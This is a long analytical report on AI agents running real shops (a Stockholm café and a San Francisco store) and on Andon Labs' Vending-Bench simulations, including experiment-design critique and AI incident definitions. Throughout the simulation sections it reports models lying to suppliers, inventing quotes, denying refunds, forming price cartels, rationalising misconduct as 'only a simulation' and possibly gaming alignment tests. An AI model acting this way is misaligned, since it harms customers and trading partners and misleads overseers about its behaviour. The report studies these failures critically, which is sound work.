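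Bureaucracy was one of the tasks Mona handled better. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It advertised for staff on LinkedIn, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona also applied for the food permits and set the menu prices. The café passed a labour inspection, which Petersson described to Fortune as one of the most striking moments.

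These successes came on tasks like permit applications, which have a form, a list of requirements and an official who replies if something is missing. An agent that reads and writes well gets corrected until it succeeds. By contrast, nobody at a wholesaler is likely to ask why a small café wants so many tomatoes. But the officials had not volunteered to correct an AI's paperwork, and Willison (2026) objected to experiments that take up the time of outsiders who never agreed to take part.

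Mona was much worse at running the kitchen. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, along with four first-aid kits and 6,000 napkins. It ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff explained that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

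Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the limited context window. Once an old order drops out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". That explains repeat orders well and may account for some of the surplus bread. It does not explain the eggs, because avoiding that mistake required knowing about the missing stove, not about earlier purchases. It does not explain the tomatoes either. Mona remembered that fresh ones had been spoiling too quickly, but responded by buying 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

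The order for 6,000 napkins was large but not absurd, since napkins don't spoil. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026), a report published on a coffee-trade site, put the number of customers at 50 to 80 a day. At one napkin each, the order would last 75 to 120 days.

The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame". A large screen showed the café's revenue and bank balance in real time, and customers could talk to Mona directly. Business Today wrote in late April that most customers had no idea that an AI ran the place. It is doubtful that most stayed unaware for long with the screen and shelf on view, though some passers-by surely didn't know. An Associated Press report, carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), found that many customers were amused by the visit. Mona's mistakes had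 become part of what drew people in, so the early sales are a poor measure of how well Mona was managing the café.

### Sales and losses

The Associated Press reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of just over $21,000. News sites drew opposite conclusions from the café's first weeks. Landymore wrote in Futurism that the AI was driving the café out of business. The payments news site PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) on 15 May.

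Neither conclusion follows from the figures. The budget had fallen by more than $16,000, but much of that went on the one-time setup costs that every new café has. Landymore mentions these costs but then writes as though needless supplies had used up three quarters of the money. It is also unclear whether the remaining balance included sales revenue, and if it did, total spending was closer to $22,000. The boom amounted to $5,700 in sales over about two weeks, or roughly $400 a day, from which the café had to pay for ingredients, wages and rent.

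*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported on 12 November that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fee for running the model matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

One purchase can serve several people, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the 50 to 80 daily customers of the spring, but the fall is still very large. The early customers had spent about $5 to $8 each, and at that rate nine purchases would bring in at most about $72. The model cost as much as this every day, which would have been less than a fifth of the $400 in revenue on an average day in April. The café's main problem in November was therefore a lack of customers, which a cheaper model would not have solved.

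It is harder to say why they stopped coming. The novelty may have worn off, and outdoor seating is of little use in Stockholm in November. Many cafés with human managers also fail, and Andon Labs had no similar café with a human manager for comparison.

Fewer figures are available for the San Francisco shop. Within two weeks of the opening, Luna forecast a profit in three months, but the founders called that unlikely in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report by KTVU. In August, four months after opening, the shop had made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs said it had never expected one. A reporter from the local news site SFGate visited in September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up the result as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

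A rough calculation shows how much harder this business was than a vending machine. The website listed 56 opening hours a week. If one attendant earned $20 an hour, wages would come to $1,120 a week. A shop that keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods would need $2,240 in weekly sales to cover those wages, or $40 for every hour it was open, before paying any rent. Claudius had neither expense, because a fridge needs no attendant and Anthropic supplied the floor space.

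The café was still trading in mid-November 2026. The shop was open in September, with most of its lease left to run. It is not clear whether either was in business in December.

### Protection for the staff

Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employed everyone at the San Francisco shop, with guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote when it launched the shop, and added "For now." Petersson said the company would step in if an agent made an illegal or unethical decision, but he thought the dismissal was neither, since the attendance policy had been clear.

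This is a substantial safeguard, and the dismissal shows that Andon Labs used it. It also means the shop did not really test what happens to people who work for an AI. If Luna had forgotten to pay somebody, they could still have turned to the company. The Next Web doubted that such an arrangement would survive in an ordinary business, which would install an AI manager to save money on human ones.

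The guarantee covered only people who already had a job there. An applicant whom Luna rejected after a five-minute call had no guaranteed pay and may not have known that an AI had made the decision. Suppliers and customers had to rely on Andon Labs noticing a problem. In June, Torous and Noorily waited two weeks for their mugs.

The safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the company's public position. Y Combinator's listing for Andon Labs opens with the claim that safety from humans in the loop "is a mirage", and Petersson told Fortune that the aim was to have no human "decision-makers". In practice, Luna's recommendation had to pass a human review before it could affect somebody's job. Andon Labs could answer that the review is temporary and that the trials exist to find out what could replace it, but so far the trials have mostly produced reasons to keep it.

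### Research or publicity

Barmann described the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it, and admitted that writing about it helped with the marketing. Several facts support his view. The shop's website put its press coverage near the top, including the front page of The New York Times. Andon Labs makes its money from AI companies, not from running shops. *What happens when AI runs a store*, from the technology newsletter Sources, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shared one of Andon Labs' benchmark results to mock Anthropic. Because its customers follow this kind of news, Andon Labs can gain a lot from the shop's publicity even if the shop loses money.

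Andon Labs says its purpose is instead to record how AI managers fail, measure how much autonomy they can responsibly have, and develop rules for AI employers before such employers are common. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the café was meant to show "what ethical questions arise" when an AI employs people and runs a business.

*On Running a Real Business*, a reply to sceptics posted on Luna's blog 13 days after the opening, concedes that some customers came only because of the AI and that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. In the shop's defence, it cites growing revenue, agreements to sell local artists' work on commission, and a new book club. Growth in the first 13 days means little, because every new shop starts from nothing. What SFGate found in September supports the concession more than the defence.

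The trials' findings are a better guide to the dispute than Andon Labs' willingness to publish embarrassing failures. A research group would publish them, but so would a company that wanted headlines, since a story about a painter in Afghanistan attracts more attention than a month of correct invoices. Vending-Bench had no job applicants or employees, so it could not have revealed that a model would withhold the fact that it was an AI in order to hire people, or that an AI manager would forget its own handbook. These are real discoveries, whatever the shop did for the company's reputation. Barmann himself allowed that the stunt might be a preview of what ordinary businesses will do.

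The charge that this was publicity applies more strongly to how Andon Labs reported its results. Anecdotes about eggs and toilet seat covers spread easily, but other businesses would have learned more from regular accounts for the shop that included wages, rent and the cost of the model. The café did better here, since anyone who walked in could see its balance on the wall.

### Opening the platform

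In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it would let others use the platform on which it had run its own trials. SFGate's unflattering account of its visit came out at the same time, and Slashdot reported both in one item.

The decision strengthens both views of the shop. To critics, the company now had a product, and the shop and café were advertisements for it. To Andon Labs, more users would produce more varied evidence than two struggling shops could.

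But Andon Labs' staff, rather than software, did much to limit the damage from the earlier failures. They read the vending machines' chats and later reminded Luna of its handbook. Such a small team can watch a shop, a café and some vending machines fairly closely, but not hundreds of other people's businesses. Owners who use the platform would have to do that work themselves, and unlike Andon Labs, they would gain no research from an agent's mistakes.

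## Simulated businesses since late 2025: higher profits and new misconduct

While the café and the gift shop lost money, AI agents in Andon Labs' simulations repeatedly set new profit records. They also lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and fixed prices with rivals, whereas Claudius had usually erred by being too generous.

### A full year, and then competitors

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee of the first version, but a run now lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs added difficulties based on what it learned from its real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

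The scoring is also simpler. Only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so an agent can no longer score well by piling up unsold stock, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the first version. The system prompt gives the agent the role of Charles Paxton, who manages a machine for Vendings and Stuff, and tells it that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

Unlike the first version of Vending-Bench, Vending-Bench Arena has several agents compete by running their own machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately. Price wars are common, which gives the agents an incentive to agree to end them.

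### Scores up to September 2026

*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an article on the fan site Claude World, reports that Google's Gemini 3 held the record of $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with nearly three times Gemini 3's balance. A straight line that Andon Labs fitted to the leading models' scores rises by $822 a month. Results from the first version of Vending-Bench are not on the same scale.

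The table shows the average balances from the solo test alongside the conduct reported in either test. The most recent entries come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Tested by | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, coordinated prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
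| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $7,524 | Cited true prices, refused price agreements |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | $9,619 | Paid refunds, broke two truces with rivals |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds, joined price cartels |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
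| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | September 2026 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1, from another Anthropic line, made only $5,422. Opus 5 set a record in July by beating Opus 4.7 by $245, but that lead is too small to mean much because Andon Labs gives margins of error of about $2,100 and $1,200 on the two averages.

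A high score does not require misconduct either, since the model that earned the most never lied. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in Arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, said it won with clean tactics. Altman is not a neutral judge, but Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

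### Invented quotes and price cartels

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs needed a way to tell lies from mistakes. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test is stricter than the one Andon Labs applied to its office agents in 2025, when it could often only guess whether a false statement was deliberate.

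Opus 5.5 lied under this definition. In one run, it took the prices it had agreed with a wholesaler, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that the wholesaler had charged the lower prices for months. It had dealt with the wholesaler for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price, which saved 35 cents a can.

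Human buyers also bluff like this, and many would call it negotiation. Some of the other conduct is harder to excuse. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw from sale, and Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

Price-fixing agreements between competitors, known as cartels, appear mostly in Arena. In five games there against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose them, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, but it still finished last.

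In other business simulations, which Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is only suggestive, because a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

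### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and described it as its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best follows its makers' intentions and values (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*). Andon Labs' account of how the model ran a vending business, summarised on 3 August in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), was much less flattering.

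Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed that the rivals divide the products among themselves or set minimum prices. Dividing a market between competitors is also a standard antitrust offence. By Andon Labs' later count, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

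Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these truces were promises to stop undercutting each other, breaking them was dishonest towards the rivals but would have lowered prices for customers. The number of broken truces is therefore not a measure of harm to the public.

Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, or about $1.42 per simulated year, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.

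If Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol faced similar complaints, refusing refunds saved Opus 5 only about $108 a year, roughly 1% of what it typically had at the end of a solo run. GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds and still won. The record of $11,182 is Opus 5's solo score, so the cartels and broken truces in the competitive runs cannot have produced it, although TechRepublic attributed it to those runs.

### Why the models behaved this way

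The implications for a real shop depend on why the models did this. The prompt is an obvious possible cause, because it gives a single goal and defines success by the balance alone. An employee with the same instructions might well cut corners.

But the prompt cannot explain why models behaved so differently under it. GPT-6 Astra never lied. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, although its predecessor had colluded in every Arena game. Seymour Cash was also told to put profit first, yet it approved lenient treatment far more often than it refused it. The prompt seems to allow ruthless behavior, but whether a model engages in it seems to depend largely on its training. A direct test would be to run the same models again with an added sentence in the prompt forbidding lies and price agreements.

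Another explanation is the models' awareness that they were in a simulation. There is direct evidence of this for Fable 5, which wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs thought that such awareness often helped it rationalise misconduct. Yet in one run Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". So it looked for another excuse after rejecting the simulation as one. Opus 5's reported reasoning about refunds is weaker evidence of simulation awareness, because an agent in a real shop could also notice that nobody was punishing it.

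Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. This counts against another possible explanation, that a model might treat the test as a game in which bluffing an opponent is good play. The test does have rivals, scores and a winner, but a player who thinks that anything goes should have no objection to fraud. Andon Labs speculated that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, and outright fraud is easier to detect than a quiet agreement on prices. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), the company's summary of an earlier model, likewise described that model as "Scared of getting caught".

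A more mundane explanation is that training probably targets recognisable crimes such as fraud much more than it targets exaggerating a wholesaler's quote. This fits at least as well, and it also fitted Claudius's uneven refusals. The models' written reasoning is not enough on its own to support any of these explanations, since a model may not write down everything that shapes its decisions.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 5 did better than any recent model on Anthropic's alignment and welfare tests, but Zvi Mowshowitz suspected in *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 commentary, that it was mainly "the best test taker". If he is right, the good results on those tests and the cartels in Arena could both come from the model working out what each test rewards and doing it. Neither result would then reliably show how the model would treat a real customer.

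Even on the most charitable reading, a model that behaves badly only in simulations must be able to recognise one, and these agents have been poor judges of where they were. Claudius, for example, operated for a time as if it were a Soviet vending machine. A dishonest supplier could try to persuade an agent that it was in a test and that nobody would miss the money.

### From pushover to sharp dealer

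Customers usually exploited the agent in the 2025 shops, but in the 2026 simulations the agent often did the exploiting. The reversal is clearest in refunds, which tripled in Anthropic's shops under Seymour Cash, while Opus 5 paid almost none in the simulations.

Opus 4.8 shows how hard it can be to correct one fault without bringing back the other. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found it better aligned than its predecessors but less profitable. In a post listed by Backlist, which ranks posts from X, Petersson pointed to Anthropic's own report on the model, which named weak resistance to hostile agents as a failing. The more honest model was therefore also easier to exploit, though GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that this trade-off is not inevitable.

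A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to put in charge of a shop, because an agent also raises its balance by withholding refunds and deceiving suppliers into giving discounts. Opus 5 was right that the simulation had no clear penalty, but a real customer can dispute a card payment, complain to a regulator or tell everyone in the building.

The score also does not measure the weakness that ruined the newsroom shop. Simulated customers can demand refunds, but they do not build up long false stories or forge documents. A model that bargains hard with simulated wholesalers might still give everything away to a persistent reporter, or struggle to find any customers. On Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI models invent businesses and run them in the real world, a company called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503 by early December 2026.

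## What the trials show about AI agents in business, and how strongly

Vending-Bench is a controlled test. Andon Labs gives every model the same prompt and simple tools. The founders told Latent Space that they do this to test the model and not the scaffolding. The live trials were much looser. Anthropic called Project Vend a "free-form experiment", and Petersson said that he and Backlund choose projects by asking what would be fun. Running a real shop sounded fun to them, and "maybe also scientifically useful". The shop was useful, but the trials support some claims about AI agents in business far better than others.

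### How the trials fall short as experiments

None of the trials had a comparison shop run by a person. The first office shop lost about a fifth of its money, but nobody knows how a human manager would have done with the same fridge and the same colleagues pressing for discounts. The office also distorted demand. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that people with free snacks nearby have little reason to buy any, so they may be paying for the experience of dealing with an AI.

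Anthropic revealed the project only after the first trial, so it did not publish criteria for success in advance. It wrote in its report that failure would suggest "vibe management" was not yet the new "vibe coding" (letting AI write software with little checking). Although the shop failed, Anthropic predicted AI middle managers in the same report.

In the second phase, the model, tools, prompts and customers all changed within months. Anthropic had four machines by December 2025, enough to test every combination of old and new model with old and new scaffolding at the same time. But each combination would have had only one machine, so a difference between New York and London might have come from the offices. Another Hacker News commenter suspected that employees had behaved better because they wanted their company's shop to succeed. There is no evidence of that, but Anthropic admitted that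 employees had tired of pressing for deals, which could also have improved the shop's results.

The published results also leave out the cost of human help. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both to move goods and to get them out of trouble with customers. At Andon Market, Petersson said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, yet the personal-finance site Moneywise reported that Andon Labs' staff still approved significant purchases. Luna's blog post *On Running a Real Business* lists tinned seafood and greeting cards as orders that no human approved first. Both accounts may be true if those orders were small, but only a full log of decisions would show how much Luna did alone.

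Some of the human help would be hard to log. In an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Slashdot, shop clerk Felix Carson said "it's almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction so as not to leave the sales floor unattended, which means he is doing some of the managing himself. Carson still called Luna a "decent manager".

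Uncounted human help makes an agent's success weaker evidence of its ability and its failure stronger evidence of its limits. Andon Labs' office agents had made no meaningful profit by August 2025 even with regular help, which is good evidence that they could not have run the machines alone. Help can also be expensive for such small businesses. Sales of $14,000 across seven machines come to $2,000 each. If 40% of that was left after paying for goods, 32 hours of human help at $25 an hour would use up the remaining $800.

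Both companies mostly described individual episodes and rarely reported how often they happened. If people tried to fool each of Andon Labs' seven machines three times every working day, they would make 105 attempts a week. Andon Labs' safety report describes only a handful of tricks that worked, so readers can't tell how often the agents gave in.

The companies also had an interest in the results, since Anthropic sells the model and Andon Labs sells tests and now offers Pion, the platform it opened to others in September 2026. Reports of failure can serve that interest too. One Hacker News commenter thought the failures were excellent marketing, because readers who laugh at Claude's shopkeeping implicitly accept that it is good at other things. The selection therefore probably favours vivid stories more than flattering ones.

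### One fridge and a vending business

People in the vending trade objected instead to the trial's narrow scope. Maras (2025), in *Will AI replace traditional vending?*, argued that a single machine, serviced by a partner's staff, is weak evidence about an industry that earns its money by serving many machines along a route. The trial did not test route planning, warehousing, maintenance, product waste or internal theft. Maras cites a Coca-Cola bottler that reported 15% fewer restocking trips and 6% more revenue over two years with the help of AI analytics. Claudius never did the kind of work that saved those trips, because Andon Labs' staff decided how to get the goods to the fridge.

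This is a fair objection to claims about the vending industry, but Anthropic's claim was more modest. It called the shop a preliminary test of whether an AI can manage and acquire economic resources, and a trial with a fridge can show that an agent sells below cost. The objection does more to weaken Petersson's estimate that full automation is zero years away for a vending company. He has run machines in several offices, but he hasn't published a test of an agent managing a fleet of vans and a warehouse.

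Backlund was more cautious about Luna. According to the Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, he said that it could do each task individually, but that turning a profit might need "a strategic element". Andon Labs had also found its 2025 agents good at small tasks and poor at long-term planning, and Petersson said much the same of Vendo. This pattern has decent support, although all three observations come from the company that built the agents.

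### What a single case can prove

One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The case of the $5 laptops showed that an AI shopkeeper can trust an impostor, and this holds however unusual the office was.

A single success proves much less. Vendo rejected a forged letter at Fortune, but even an agent that accepts nine in ten such letters would sometimes reject one. To be 95% confident that an agent accepts fewer than 5% of forgeries, testers would need to see it reject 59 in a row, assuming the attempts are independent.

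A failure that recurs across trials is stronger evidence than any one episode, so the table sorts the main failures by trial. One entry refers to Mona's application for outdoor seating, for which it sent Swedish police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, Random Chaos' summary of Willison's post. Another refers to Andon Labs' finding that its office agents sometimes gave customers the wrong order status because the right information no longer fitted in the context window.

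| Failure | First office shop | Second phase and other office machines | The Wall Street Journal | Fortune | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to customers | Discounts, a free cube | Cheap credit, $1 Happy Hour | Everything free, twice | None reported | None reported, but gave way to an employee | None reported |
| Invented facts | Payment account, Sarah | Amazon tool, safety inspection | Cash beside the machine | Purchases never made | Signing the lease | Sketch of a street |
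| Lost memory | Discount codes back within days | Wrong order status | Suspected | Lost orders | Handbook, staff schedule | Forgotten orders |
| Poor pricing or buying | Cubes below cost | Hats at a loss | PlayStation bought to give away | Everything ordered the night before | Toilet seat covers, candles | Eggs, canned tomatoes |
| False authority accepted | Made-up discount codes | Fake staff profile, unproven votes | Invented rule, forged minutes | None reported; forged letter rejected | None reported | None reported |
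| Ignorance of law | None reported | Wage below the legal minimum | None clear | None reported | None established | None reported |

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invented facts, with cases in all six columns. Ignorance of the law is much less well documented. The job offer at $10 an hour is a clear case, but Claudius had already cited the age limits when it offered cigarettes to journalists, so it did not make that offer out of ignorance.

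When a trial reported no failure of a particular kind, often nobody had tried to cause one. Vendo had nothing to sell, and no one is known to have shown Luna forged board minutes. False authority also arose without forgery when one of Andon Labs' office agents created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

The recurrence has a weakness as evidence too, because Andon Labs built the agents in every column. A fault in its scaffolding could recur at each site and look like a fault of language models in general. Invented facts, at least, also appeared in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. An agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and blamed a house move it had invented. Anthropic suspected that the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online.

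### What limited the losses, and what caused them

The claim that purchase approval limited losses is well supported, because we can trace each step without a second shop for comparison. An agent agreed to sell the laptops, but a person had to complete the order, and nobody did. The newsroom's PlayStation shows that approval works only if the approver has a reason to refuse.

The evidence for procedures is slightly weaker. Anthropic thought compulsory price checks were among its most effective changes, but it had also changed the model. The checks plausibly helped, because a shopkeeper who looks up an item's cost before quoting a price is unlikely to sell below cost by accident. One Hacker News commenter noted that ordinary software can enforce a minimum price without a language model. That would make the shop safer, but a profit would then be weaker evidence of the agent's business sense.

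Training models to be helpful could plausibly cause the giveaways, but nobody has tested this. Anthropic "speculated" about it in June 2025 and still only suspected it in December. The best evidence is that all of Andon Labs' office agents were too eager to please, and that agents commonly gave discounts after being explicitly told not to.

Another possible cause is the number of customer messages. The instruction to make a profit takes up a few lines at the top of the text, while customers may add hundreds of messages asking for something cheaper. Andon Labs found that a reminder about profit often brought an agent back to its task, which fits this explanation. But an agent that is eager to please would also obey a reminder from its operator, so the result fits both explanations.

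Later simulations count against the simplest version of the training theory, because Claude Opus 5 paid almost no refunds in them even though it is also a general-purpose assistant. To test the theory properly, Anthropic could give only one of two copies of a model the business training the company proposed in June 2025, then have both serve the same customers with the same tools.

### Whether a person could run the machine better

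Petersson made his boldest claim about the office machine in June 2026, when he told Lichtenberg that humans could hardly do better. The steady profits from October 2025 give this some support. But he also said the machine's boring success began in about September 2025, and three months later Anthropic joked that a cynic might call it a business that could not "yet reliably make a profit on even the most in-demand items".

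The remark that humans couldn't do much better might also be true without being very impressive. A small fridge in an office full of free snacks can earn only so much, so a brilliant manager and an average one might earn about the same.

For others to check the claim, Andon Labs would have to publish weekly sales after refunds and discounts, the cost of the goods, losses from theft and spoilage, and any credit customers could still spend. It would also have to publish the cost of running the model and the hours its staff spent on each kind of help. Finally, it would need the same accounts from a person running a similar machine.

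The hours of human work could easily decide whether an agent does better than a human manager. Suppose a human manager makes $200 a week before wages and works four hours at $25 an hour, which leaves $100. An agent makes only $150 but costs $30 to run, which leaves $120. If somebody has to spend one hour a week fixing the agent's problems, at the same wage, the agent leaves $95, less than the human.

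Publicly displayed accounts can mislead if they are partial. SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that screens at Andon Market in September 2026 showed Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. One attendant, at an assumed $1,120 a week, would have cost about $24,600 over 22 weeks. That leaves about $15,400 of the $40,000 drop, plus any sales revenue, to pay for rent, stock, fittings and the model. This seems too little for five months in Cow Hollow, so Andon Labs may be paying some of the costs from another account. SFGate's reporter, who claimed no science education beyond about the first year of college, wrote that the experiment "hasn't been set up to yield proper results".

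### A closer approach to an experiment

Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, came much closer. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then haggled with each other in Slack for a week, and nobody could step in. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

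Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, or 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05.

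The people with the weaker agent barely noticed, rating their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, against 4.05 for people with Opus. This is a good reason to distrust impressions of how well an agent runs a shop, including Petersson's and Carson's. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 69 people.

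Participants exchanged goods only after one of the all-Opus markets, not after the two that compared the models. This probably made little difference to the bargaining, because they did not know which market was real. A bigger limitation is that the agents dealt only with other agents, on behalf of volunteers, in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. Nobody tried to deceive the agents with forged documents, and no humans negotiated for comparison. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that a better model gets better prices from a weaker one, but it doesn't show whether either could cope with people trying to deceive it, as happened in the newsroom trial.

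### A trial that would settle more

A better trial of AI shopkeepers might use shops in a dozen similar offices. An AI agent would run four, a person would run four, and a simple program would run the other four by adding a fixed mark-up to the cost of each item and reordering whatever sold. The program is included because an agent that cannot beat it adds risk without any benefit. All the shops would have the same starting money, suppliers and spending limits. After eight weeks the managers would swap shops, so that one generous office could not decide the result.

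The model, prompt and tools would stay fixed throughout. To test whether a new model or better scaffolding helps, the organisers would need extra shops that differ only in that respect. Human managers and agents would answer customers through the same chat channel, and customers would know they might be talking to either.

Hostile testing would come afterwards, so that it couldn't affect the ordinary sales figures. Paid testers would try the same forged papers, invented rules and long false stories on every agent and every human manager. If about sixty attempts of each kind all failed, that would support a claim that fewer than 5% succeed. It is important to include the human managers because nobody has measured how many of them would fall for well-forged board minutes.

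Staff would record every intervention, how long it took and what the agent had been about to do. The organisers could then publish both the profit after deducting the cost of this help and an estimate of what the shop would have lost without it. Someone other than the model's maker and the shop's operator should keep these records and publish them in full, including those from uneventful weeks.

As a cheaper first step, Petersson has suggested that a company let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business and compare its decisions with the real ones. A vending company could use this to test the route planning and warehousing that Maras found missing, without misrouting any real vans. But a shadow manager has no real customers to haggle with, so this method would miss the kind of giveaways that ruined the newsroom shop.

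Unless some of the businesses that use Pion agree on common rules and publish their accounts, they will mostly produce more anecdotes.

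## How incident trackers and laws classify the failures

Two public trackers already collect anecdotes of this kind. One is the AI Incident Database, and the other is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have defined which failures companies must report to the authorities.

Definitions of an AI incident differ widely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. The OECD's monitor lists the first office shop as an AI incident because it lost just over $200, while California's threshold for property damage is about $1 billion.

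### What the trackers count as harm

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
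- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

A hazard has the same possible causes as an incident, but the harm has not happened. The events or circumstances could plausibly lead to any of the same four harms. Near misses count as hazards.

The accompanying notes broaden these definitions. They count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, psychological harm as harm to health, and deliberate misuse as use. The definitions set no minimum amount of harm, although a separate category of "serious" incidents covers deaths and other grave harm. Tests are not exempt, because the definition covers development as well as use. Perset and Aranda point out that a system can do harm before it is widely deployed.

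*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), updated in October, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is enough because the database records what public sources report without ruling on whether it is true. The OECD would call a near harm a hazard rather than an incident.

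A danger that has not yet led to an event is classified separately as an issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that many reports of such dangers had piled up in the review queue because they did not fit the definition of an incident.

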